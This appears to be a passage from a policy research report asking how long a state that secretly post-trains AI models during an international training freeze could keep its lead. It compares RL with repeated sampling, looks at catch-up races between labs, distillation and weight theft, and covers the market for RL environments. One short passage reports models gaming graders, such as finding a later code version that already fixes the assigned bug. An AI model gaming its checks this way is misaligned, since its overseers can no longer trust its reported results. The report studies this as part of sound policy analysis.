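This is partly because RL can only reinforce successful attempts that the model actually makes. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised update that changes the model as little as possible while raising its success rate on one problem. The update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If the success rate rises from 5% to 60%, each correct answer becomes 12 times as likely. A correct answer that had a one-in-a-billion chance then has a twelve-in-a-billion chance, which is still too low for the model to produce it in practice.

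In this idealised version, pass@k never falls. Real training changes weights the model uses for every problem, so improving on one problem can make it worse or better at others. RL can therefore shrink the range of problems a model solves, and might also extend it.

The RL runs in most of these comparisons were small. A run of 450 steps, with 128 problems a step and eight attempts at each, makes about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of what R1-Zero had. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let RL models lastingly outperform their base models. Base models have also changed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a new base model, notes that recent ones from Alibaba and Nvidia can solve hard tasks without any solved examples, even when they succeed infrequently. The report uses pass@k with many attempts because base models often make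 formatting errors and their results vary a lot between attempts.

### Getting more from a model without training it

Blind retries are crude and need a checker. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) present a method that needs neither training nor a checker. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and ordinary sampling draws answers in proportion to these probabilities. Karan and Du raise each complete answer's probability to the fourth power before drawing, which makes likely answers much more likely.

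This differs from lowering the "temperature", a standard setting that favours likely tokens one at a time. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. Opening A has a 40% chance and always leads to the same answer. Opening B has a 60% chance and leads to three different answers, each with a 20% chance overall. Lowering the temperature so that each token's probability is raised to the fourth power increases B's chance to about 84%, because B is the likelier first step. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power instead increases A's chance to about 84%, because A leads to the likeliest answer. In a mathematics problem, B might be a first step that looks promising but has no good continuation.

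Computing these probabilities exactly would mean listing every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version by a rule that favours the more probable one. After ten rewrites it moves to the next 192 tokens. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, with one final answer per question. The RL version had trained only on mathematics.

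| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Lower temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, the new method achieved 87% of the gain from RL. Lowering the temperature alone achieved 67%, with no extra compute. Comparing an RL model with a raw model on default settings can therefore overstate the effect of training, because anyone could get much of the same gain by lowering the raw model's temperature.

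The method also did better than RL at programming, which the RL run had not covered. Its even more favourable results with Microsoft's Phi-3.5 are weak evidence, because RL had barely improved that model at mathematics (from 40.0% to 40.6%).

The rewriting takes extra computing every time someone uses the model:

cost multiplier = rewrites per block × answer length / (4 × block length)

With ten rewrites, answers of 679 tokens and blocks of 192, the method takes 8.84 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. This multiplier grows with the length of the answer, so a 10,000-token answer would take 130 times as much at the same settings. Reasoning models such as R1 write thousands of tokens, whereas the RL model in this comparison averaged only 671. The experiment therefore shows that sampling can replace a small RL run on short problems, but not that it could replace R1-Zero's programme.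 *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) is one of several follow-ups aimed at making the method more efficient, and uses the model's uncertainty to guide the rewriting.

### Longer training on less familiar tasks

The best-known evidence for the view that RL creates abilities comes from ProRL, a long RL programme that Liu, Diao and colleagues published in May 2025. They argue that base models match RL-trained ones only in fields, such as mathematics, that their original training covered well, and that in other fields long RL can take a model beyond what its base model could do. They started from a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In that respect, it resembles a model in a freeze more than the raw models in most other studies do.

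Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested the result with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The table shows some of the puzzles. They doubled the number of attempts between measurements, so the fourth column gives the first measured number at which the starting model did at least as well as the RL model did in one attempt.

| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | After RL, one attempt | Attempts the starting model needs to match | Starting model and RL model at the largest number tested |
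|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 61% | 87% | 8 | 100% and 100% |
| Making palindromes | 15% | 92% | 64 | 100% and 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 64 | 100% and 100% |
| Colouring a graph, hard version | 12% | 96% | 1,024 | 100% and 100% |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% and 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2% | 10% | 16 | 35% and 49% |

For geometry, a lawful user could get the same result without the training, at eight times the running cost. For the graph with 20 points, this takes thousands of attempts. It is easy to check answers to these puzzles (for example, by looking at whether two neighbouring points share a colour), but a state would not want to pay 4,096 times as much for each one. In boxnet, the starting model needs 16 attempts to match one attempt by the RL model, and it still scores 15 points lower when both models get 16,384 attempts.

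Across all 3,404 questions, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on all its attempts at 175 that the starting model solved. Wu and colleagues count this as a net loss. A cheater would avoid this loss by running the original model as well. With more than a thousand attempts per question, its gain over the lawful users would be the 48 questions, or 1.4% of the total. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics, which fits the argument that there is more to gain in less familiar fields.

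Whether a problem counts as "never solved" depends on how many attempts the model gets. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it could in principle solve almost any problem. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.04%. A user who pays for each attempt can treat such a rate as zero.

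### New combinations of old skills

A model can have two skills and still fail at a task that needs both. Several studies test whether RL fixes this. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models handled larger sets of numbers than they had trained on and found solutions with structures absent from the training problems. This suggests that they were reusing parts of earlier solutions.

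*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69.4% of three-part problems, against 40.3% for one trained with RL on single problems. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the model became more reliable at combining steps, but it may have been able to do so occasionally before this training.

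Other experiments found less evidence of new abilities. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem required two of those skills together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Its models learned to do short calculations and were then trained with RL on chains of three to five of them. RL taught them these longer chains if they had already seen supervised examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the models could do each part. That conflicts with a study by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in which models learned through RL to combine skills they already had. How often a model produces a correct combination by itself may explain the disagreement.

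A permitted base model from a leading developer will have been trained on many examples of skills used together, so a cheater would rarely start from nothing but would still need the right tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them. The same applies to agents, which have to use the result of one step to decide on the next, so a state that wanted a better agent would need multi-step tasks with results it could check.

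### Agents and long tasks

Retries should fall furthest behind on agent tasks, because an agent's later steps depend on what it finds in the earlier ones. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using questions that require two searches in order, such as what nationality a certain film's director is. They varied the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each.

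They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on 200 questions. They then tested it on 100 new questions of the two-search type, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. The original model solved 77 questions at least once, and the RL model solved 81. The gap grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. A third version, which learned from written examples of the same 200 questions, solved 73.

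Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extends what agents can do, but the evidence is weak. The RL model solved five questions that the original model didn't, and missed one that the original solved. If RL had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about one time in five. With a single attempt, the RL model scored 33.5%, slightly below the original's 36.3%, so this was not a typical successful RL run. Zhai and colleagues themselves describe the change as a shift in weight among strategies the original model already had. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, is more pessimistic. It argues that RL has left the base model's limits "largely unbreached", partly because models learn only from their own attempts and rewards are rare.

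Two searches are also a long way from a job that takes a person days. A simple calculation shows what changes with length. Suppose the original model gets each step right 95% of the time and the retrained one 99%, and that a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then:

| Length of the job | Original model | Retrained model | Complete attempts the original needs to match one by the retrained model |
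|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 60% | 90% | 3 |
| 50 steps | 7.7% | 61% | 12 |
| 200 steps | 0.0035% | 13% | about 4,100 |

If a retrained model is four percentage points more reliable than the original at each step of a 200-step task, it is thousands of times more likely to complete the whole task, even though the original can also do each step. Whether reinforcement learning "creates" an ability therefore matters little here, because anyone with a limited budget could not run the original model enough times to complete the task.

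But if the user can check each step and retry it once when it fails, the original model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and it finishes the 200-step job 61% of the time, using about 5% more computing. Software work often allows this, because a programmer can test each change and undo it. An attacker trying to break into a defended network may not get a second try, because the first failure can alert the defenders. In research, the only real check on an idea may be an experiment that takes weeks.

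### Reach and reliability

The two sides often measure different things. Yue and colleagues test which problems a model can solve within hundreds of attempts, mostly in mathematics and programming, which are common in base models' training data. Much of the evidence for new abilities is higher average scores on puzzles or combinations that are rarer in general data. RL can make a model far more reliable while the range of problems it can solve stays the same or shrinks, and most of the results fit this pattern.

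A cheater's edge depends on both reach and reliability, since the lawful users' best performance includes whatever retries they have the computing power to run, which might be many. Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. For a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, with 37 billion active parameters, a 10,000-token attempt uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. In the opening example, the untrained model needed 18 attempts to match one by the trained model, so the 17 extra attempts would add about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per problem. Lawful users could make those extra attempts on more than nine million problems before using as much computing as R1-Zero's RL did. If each problem needed 4,096 attempts, they would reach the same total after about 40,000 problems.

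They would also have more chips to run the model on, about 400 times as many as the hidden project has in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Unless the cheater risked running its model in declared data centres, the others could make many attempts for each one the cheater made.

### Where lawful attempts could replace secret training

Lawful users could most easily match the gains from extra RL in programming against a good set of tests and in mathematics with proofs that a computer can verify. Checking answers takes little compute, attempts can run in parallel, and base models already know the field. Lawful users could probably match most of the gains at ten to a few hundred times the running cost per problem, so on familiar problems RL would mainly save the cheater money.

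For short questions without a checker, such as many in science, a lower temperature and methods like Karan and Du's could replace part of the training. Such methods use around nine times as much compute as ordinary sampling for answers of a few hundred tokens, and the compute needed rises steeply for longer ones. Nobody has shown that this approach can compete with a model trained in a large RL programme.

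On unfamiliar kinds of problem, retrying is a poor substitute for training. The graph with 20 points shows that a model can need thousands of attempts even when checking is trivial, and in boxnet the gap remained after more than sixteen thousand. A state that trained a model on a neglected field could therefore have an advantage that other states could remove only by doing their own training. The MIRI draft allows such training up to a limit.

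Retrying helps least on long tasks whose steps are hard to check or repeat. A small gain in reliability is worth most on these tasks, and failed attempts do more harm than wasting computing time. But the same features make the tasks hard to train on, because RL also needs a grader and many attempts. A secret project would have to build realistic practice tasks with reliable grading before it could gain much.

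## How quickly could rivals match the gain?

Where repeated attempts cannot make up for missing training, the other parties have to train their own model, and the cheater keeps its edge until they do. Companies have matched each other's post-training advances several times since 2024, usually within two to eight months. But they were competing in an open market, where the leader sold its product and anyone could train a competitor. A government that broke a freeze would hide its model, and its rivals would at first still be bound by the freeze.

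### Three races since 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and released a weaker version, o1-preview. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the models' skill to large-scale reinforcement learning and shows scores rising with more of this training and more reasoning time, but does not explain how to reproduce the training. OpenAI also hid the models' raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. On the 2024 AIME, o1-preview scored 44.6% and o1 scored 74.4%, with one attempt per problem.

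Sixty-nine days later, DeepSeek (2024) released a preview of its own reasoning model and claimed to match o1-preview in mathematics. *Reasoning Revealed* reports DeepSeek's claim that the preview scored 52.5% on the AIME. The finished R1 came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, and scored 79.8%. R1 also matched o1 outside mathematics. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, four days after its release the model shared first place with o1 and a Google model on one ranking of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers.

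On 2 February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for many minutes and then writes a report. Two days later Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published an imitation that its staff had built in 24 hours. The imitation scored 55% on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching and tool use, while Deep Research scored 67%. Hugging Face built it by giving OpenAI's o1 model a search tool and a way to run code, without training any model.

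An open model trained for online research took longer to appear. Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch in September 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI released Deep Research. Alibaba's model scored 32.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, compared with 26.6% for Deep Research. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it scored 43.4%, still below Deep Research's 51.5%.

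In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Neither company explained its training in detail. In late November DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, the first open model at that level, and reported that it also solved five. By then the problems and their solutions had been public for four months, which makes DeepSeek's result a little less certain.

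| Advance | Match | Test | Scores (leader, follower) | Time between announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | preview of R1, November 2024 | AIME 2024 | 44.6%, 52.5% | 69 days |
| o1, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | AIME 2024 | 74.4%, 79.8% | 130 days |
| Deep Research, February 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch, September 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | 26.6%, 32.9% | 7½ months |
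| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 2025 olympiad | five problems, five problems | 4 months |

These intervals depend on whether they are counted from a model's announcement or its release. *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* reports that an update to R1 in late May 2025 approached the performance of OpenAI's o3. The update came six weeks after OpenAI released o3, but five months after it first announced the model and its scores.

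### Rediscovery and published methods

A rival that knows only that an advance is possible has to find its own recipe, which takes researchers, computing for experiments and the freedom to run them. DeepSeek was roughly in this position after OpenAI's announcement in September 2024, but it had a head start. In February 2024 it had published group relative policy optimization, the algorithm it later used for R1. DeepSeek matched OpenAI 130 days after the announcement, but it had been working on the problem for longer than that.

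DeepSeek may also have benefited unintentionally from OpenAI's models. It found many answers written by those models on some of the web pages in its base model's training data, and it acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them.

A published method saves rivals some of the work of matching a result, but not all of it. The closest precedent for a freeze is *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a group from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, because it started from the same model as earlier work by DeepSeek. DeepSeek had applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-32B, a raw model from Alibaba, and reached 47% on the AIME. Yu and colleagues used the algorithm as DeepSeek had published it, and their first run reached only 30%. They then changed the recipe piece by piece until the model scored 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had needed. One change, dropping questions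 on which every attempt earned the same reward, raised the score from 42% to 50%.

The work appeared in March 2025, eight weeks after DeepSeek's paper. Its first run scored 17 points below DeepSeek's own result, which suggests that a published description can leave out important details. A competent team can apparently fill those gaps within eight weeks when the task is mathematics and the answers are easy to check.

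Other companies moved about as fast. In the same month, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which, according to *Compact Reasoning*, rivalled R1 with about a twentieth as many parameters. But Alibaba had previewed an earlier version in November 2024, so it too had started before R1's methods were public.

### Distillation

A rival that can collect a model's answers can try distillation instead of searching for the recipe. DeepSeek compared distillation with direct RL on smaller models. It used R1 to produce a large set of worked answers and, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), fine-tuned open Qwen models on about 800,000 of them. For the 32-billion-parameter model there is a direct comparison on the 2024 AIME:

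| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Score with one attempt |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's RL, applied directly | 47.0% |
| Yu and colleagues' improved RL | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's answers | 72.6% |
| For comparison: R1 itself | 79.8% |

Reinforcement learning gives a model one score for thousands of tokens, whereas an example distilled from a larger model contains a complete solution in which every token guides the update. The larger model has already done the compute-intensive search for that solution.

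A rival may need very few examples to match the gain. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions, collected answers with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and used them to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had already post-trained. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when a program made it continue reasoning whenever it would have stopped early. That is above o1-preview's 44.6%, although each problem on this test is worth more than three points. On GPQA's science questions, the model scored 59.6%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%.

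*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) tested the same idea on the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Trained on R1's answers to the 920 AIME problems set between 1983 and 2023, it did better than models trained by RL from the same starting point with far more data and computing. A thousand examples cannot teach much mathematics, so they probably work because the base model already knows the material and only has to learn to reason at length. That would also explain the smaller gain in science. If a cheater used RL to build up skill in a field unfamiliar to the base model, rivals would need many more examples to copy it this way.

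Distillation also requires access. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1's licence allows people to train new models on its outputs, and R1 shows its reasoning. Most leading companies forbid the practice and some hide the reasoning, with limited success. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it did not measure how much their models had improved. If the account is accurate, a company that sells public access to a model cannot reliably keep rivals from collecting the model's answers.

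### Staff, theft and AI agents

Staff who leave a project take much of its recipe with them, including knowledge of failed experiments that no paper describes. A new employer still needs chips and data. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories. That November, after four months of development, the company presented its first model, Grok-1. It claimed better results than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which was then a year old. The case is only a rough guide to how quickly rivals could match a retrained model, because xAI also had to train a base model but could draw on published research. Staff of a secret state programme would have less opportunity to change employers, but one who defected might reveal both the violation and the recipe.

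A rival that steals the weights gets an exact match without any training. A model with 671 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 671 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about an hour and a half. Getting access to the weights is harder, and could take years or never succeed. In the best-known loss of weights, a recipient publicly posted those of Meta's first LLaMA model about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers in late February 2023.

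A rival that stole only the methods would have to repeat the training. Since R1-Zero's final run lasted about eight days, a rival with DeepSeek's code, training questions and graders could probably have matched the model within a few weeks. A rival with only the code would also have to build its own questions and graders, which may take longer than the training.

AI agents could do some of that work. The agents tested on PostTrainBench struggled to teach small models hard reasoning, which is where a large RL programme gains most. For now, then, agents are more likely to speed up a human team's experiments than to replace the team.

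### The general lag between open and closed models

Organisations that track many models give a broader picture than individual races, which may be unusual. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the frontier. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The gap seems to have been wider in the past. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

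None of these figures measures how long it takes to match post-training alone. A developer that catches up after four months may have done so with better RL, a larger base model, better general training data, or all of these. In a freeze, everyone would keep the same base model, so rivals would not have to spend months building a new one, and the cheater could not use one to pull further ahead. Both effects suggest that the general lag overstates the matching time. But the lag could also understate it. For example, some developers train with well-known tests in mind, so a model can score as well as its rival without being as useful.

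The first rival can catch up sooner than the open-model lag implies, because another company with a closed model may match an advance before open models do.

Some evidence suggests that differences in particular skills could last. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers as competitors who divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and programming. If each further improvement takes more investment than the last, a developer that is behind gains more from the same effort and closes the gap. But if one developer can improve a certain skill with less investment than the others, it may stay ahead in that skill even while overall performance converges. Data from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) fit both predictions. Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged, and the top of the ranking became more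 crowded, yet some kept their advantages in particular categories.

Even if the base models are identical, a state could still have such a cost advantage through its staff, its graders or data that nobody else has. Whether rivals could find substitutes for private data is a separate question from how fast they can copy a method.

### What rivals know and what they may do

DeepSeek and Alibaba could query OpenAI's products, read about them and train as much as they liked. Under a freeze, the other parties may not know that a better model exists. If they do know, they may still obey the limits, or they may have stopped obeying them because the agreement has collapsed or its members have authorised a response.

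Unaware rivals might still find the same improvement by chance during lawful work. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares settings in which participants can see the best solution so far with settings in which its owner withholds it. People with access can keep making small improvements to that solution, while everyone else has to make a larger leap to surpass a solution they cannot see. A freeze that restricted research as well as training would make such a leap even less likely.

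OpenAI's history gives a hint of how long a private lead can last. A commenter on the forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024) used press reports about the dispute on OpenAI's board to date the discovery behind o1 to about June or July 2023. If that dating is right, DeepSeek's preview came nearly a year and a half after the discovery but only 69 days after OpenAI announced o1. The press reports do not establish how capable OpenAI's system was in 2023, and OpenAI needed part of the time to turn the discovery into a working model. Still, competitors were free to train throughout, while states obeying a freeze would not be.

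Rivals that know about the secret model but stay within the limits could concentrate their prompts, tools and retries on the tasks at which it excels, and use whatever training the rules allow. Distillation would at least fit within the MIRI draft's computing limit. The training in *s1* took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of what the draft leaves unregulated. If R1's 800,000 answers averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for three passes would take about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, still less than a quarter of the limit. But the cheater would be foolish to offer its secret model to the public, so rivals could get its answers only by intercepting them. They would also know little about how it was trained. They might therefore narrow the gap on easily checked tasks but remain behind on the rest for as long as they complied.

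The observed catch-up times apply, with some adjustment, only to rivals who are free to train at full scale. Their clock starts at discovery, or later if governments first have to agree that a violation took place and decide how to respond. For a cheater that makes no further progress:

life of the edge = time to discovery + time to decide + matching time

Suppose a secret model is ready in January, the other parties discover it in October, they take three months to lift the limits, and they match it four months after that. The advantage lasts 16 months, only four of which are spent on matching. Halving the time to discovery would shorten the advantage by four and a half months, compared with two months for halving the matching time.

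Rivals released from the freeze would have some disadvantages compared with DeepSeek in 2024, which already had a team doing RL. After several years of a freeze, the lawful states might have few people with recent experience, and their chips would be in use for other work. They also couldn't test the secret model to see what they had to match. However, an investigation might uncover the cheater's code, training tasks or even model weights, and the rivals could then work from the method the cheater actually used. If the agreement allowed it, they could also keep a trained team and a stock of tasks and graders ready during the freeze.

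### A model of catching up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a simple equation for how a follower catches up with a leader. Capability is a single number, and the follower's progress each month has two parts:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

A follower's progress comes partly from its own research, which grows with its computing power and the quality of the models that help with the research. The rest comes from diffusion, the ideas and methods that reach the follower from the leader. The constant δ is the share of the gap between them that diffusion closes each month. Gan's calibration sets δ at 10.6%, so diffusion closes about one point of a ten-point gap in the first month, but only about half a point a month once the gap has shrunk to five.

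If the leader halts, the follower therefore slows down as it approaches, and it needs longer to draw level than its original lag would suggest. When own research proceeds at a constant speed a and the gap at the halt is G, the time is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and catches a halted leader in 12 months. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the other constants to fit them. The 81% follows from that choice, so none of these figures is a measurement. Small changes to the lag also change the diffusion share a lot. With a 12-month catch-up time, the constant-speed formula gives a share of 94% for a lag of four months, 80% for six and 58% for eight.

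Gan then varies how much of the follower's progress comes from its own research, with the lag still at six months:

| Follower's research capacity, relative to the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start of a pause | Catch-up time 24 months into the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
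| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 0.71 | none | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 1.00 | none | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

The last row describes a follower with the same computing as the leader and no diffusion. It catches up in 4.4 months rather than 12 because its own research is nearly eight times as productive as in the first row, and research does not fade as the gap closes. Catch-up times also fall during a pause, because Gan assumes that the world's computing keeps doubling every six months while capability stands still. A follower that starts later therefore has more chips to close the same gap.

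In Gan's agreement game, the follower secretly advances while the leader obeys the pause. When estimating how long rivals released from the pause would need to match a cheater, the cheater is the leader and the rivals are the followers. The cheater would probably keep advancing after the others found out, unless they could shut down its chips. Gan shows that a leader never loses its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion falls to zero as the follower draws level. To catch up, the rivals' own research must therefore be faster than the cheater's progress. If a cheater is ten points ahead and stops, rivals that gain three points a month by their own research match it in a little over three months. If it continues to gain one point a month, they need five months.

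### No leaks, and the same starting point

A well-kept secret programme would remove the diffusion term, and only the rivals' own research would remain. For a leader that has halted, at the start of a pause, Gan's formula is then:

catch-up time = (1 / γ) × ln(1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) / κ)

L is the lead, measured in months of the leader's full-speed progress, and κ is the follower's research capacity relative to the leader's. γ is the growth rate of that capacity, which doubles every year in the calibration. Research capacity rises with the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips double it.

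The follower in the main example has a κ of 0.13. Without diffusion, but with its own research unchanged, it would need about 20 months instead of 12 to make up six months of progress, so secrecy delays this weak rival by about eight months. A rival with equal computing needs 4.4 months, less than the six the leader took, because its research capacity has grown since then. If computing does not grow, the formula reduces to L / κ, and a rival with equal computing needs the full six months.

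The lawful parties would probably have far more chips than a hidden project. The formula gives a catch-up time of about a month and a half if they have ten times the cheater's computing power, and about eight days if they have 400 times, the ratio in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Eight days is not a credible forecast, because Gan's equation describes general AI progress and leaves out the time people need to identify the cheater's tasks, build graders and find a recipe that works. More chips shorten these steps only a little. Yu and colleagues needed up to eight weeks for mathematics, even with the same base model, a published algorithm and a known score to aim for.

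Starting from the same model helps the cheater early in the race. In Gan's main example, a cheating follower spends its first months catching up, which gives the other side time to respond. If both sides have the same model, the cheater is ahead as soon as its training brings any gain. Gan finds that a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress takes 12 months to build if the cheating starts when a pause begins, 7.0 months if it starts a year later, and 3.9 months if it starts after two years. This again assumes that the cheater's computing power grows as fast as everyone else's, at full national scale. A hidden cluster of fixed size would not get this speedup from starting later.

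Identical weights also make the cheater's gain easier to copy once rivals know its methods. Rivals that obtained its training code and tasks could apply them to the same model and expect much the same result, whereas a company that copies a competitor's recipe today has to adapt it to a different base model. For a task with automatic grading and a known method, the DAPO case suggests that rivals could match the gain about two months after the limits are lifted. Rivals that also had to discover the method might take four to eight months, as in the races since 2024, and longer if they could not tell what the secret model was good at.

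## Does specialised training data give a lasting advantage?

A rival that learns the cheater's method may still lack its training tasks. The companies that caught up with OpenAI trained largely on mathematics and programming problems, which anyone can collect, write or buy. A government also holds data that nobody sells, such as records of its own weapons tests, and a model trained on that data might stay ahead for longer than the few months rivals usually need to catch up. Commercial experience is evidence against this, since general models have tended to overtake models trained for one field. But developers were free to keep improving those general models, and a freeze would stop most of that improvement.

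### What training in one field requires

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that supply them with RL environments. In their examples, an environment imitates a workplace. One might be a copy of a software project with a bug, where the model has to change the code until the tests pass. Another might imitate the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service, where the model looks up certain companies' growth rates and the grader checks its figures. The imitation has to be good, and one researcher complained that many replicas of websites are too full of errors to be useful for training.

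Interviewees cared most about graders that are hard to fool. In a copied software project, for instance, the model may find a later version of the code that already fixes the bug it was asked to fix. Suppliers usually need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

Training also needs some successes to reinforce. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, that chance falls to 6%, and training wastes most of its computing power. Developers therefore mix in easier tasks, and as the model improves on those, it begins to succeed at some of the harder ones. Where developers have no reliable grader, they can instead use supervised training on examples of good work.

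A state that wants a better weapons analyst therefore needs experts to turn its archived records into tasks of suitable difficulty and check that the grading is sound. According to Barber and Denain, suppliers find it harder to manage these experts and control the quality of their work than to recruit them. A secret programme could draw only on people with the right security clearance, so it might also struggle to recruit them.

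### The market for tasks

In programming, mathematics and office work, developers can buy the specialised training data they need. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, counts more than 35 new companies that sell reinforcement learning (RL) environments. The table combines the price SemiAnalysis reports for website replicas with figures from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| Purchase | Typical price |
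|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| A detailed replica of a complex product, such as the messaging program Slack | about $300,000 |
| A developer's contract with one supplier | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Sole use of an environment | four to five times the ordinary price |

At these prices, 10,000 tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million, less than the 1,000 H100s a state might train on. Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that the computing costs $2,400 per task, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, a price of $15 per million tokens, and five training runs that reuse the task. Mechanize sells RL environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers to pay for good ones. The paper takes the figure of 64 attempts from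 DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 for R1-Zero, which would reduce the cost to $600.

Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions a year on environments for coding and computer use. Both could be right, since the larger figure was a plan and the smaller one covers only some suppliers, but they give little idea of the market's size. The market does seem to be growing fast. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the host says one supplier's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Even spending $1 billion on environments would be small next to the roughly $19 billion OpenAI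 was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

A buyer can pay for sole use of particular tasks, but its competitors can order similar ones elsewhere. In a field with an open market like this, a data advantage lasts only until rivals have ordered and checked similar data.

### Data that only one state has

Governments don't publish performance results for models trained on classified data, so any judgement has to start from what the data is like and whether it would make good training tasks.

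Weapons test records allow reliable grading because a program can compare the model's prediction with the measured result. No rival can buy the data, and simulating it would require already knowing the physics well. But there are few such records. The United States carried out about a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. At that rate, a thousand tasks would last 31 steps before the model had to repeat them.

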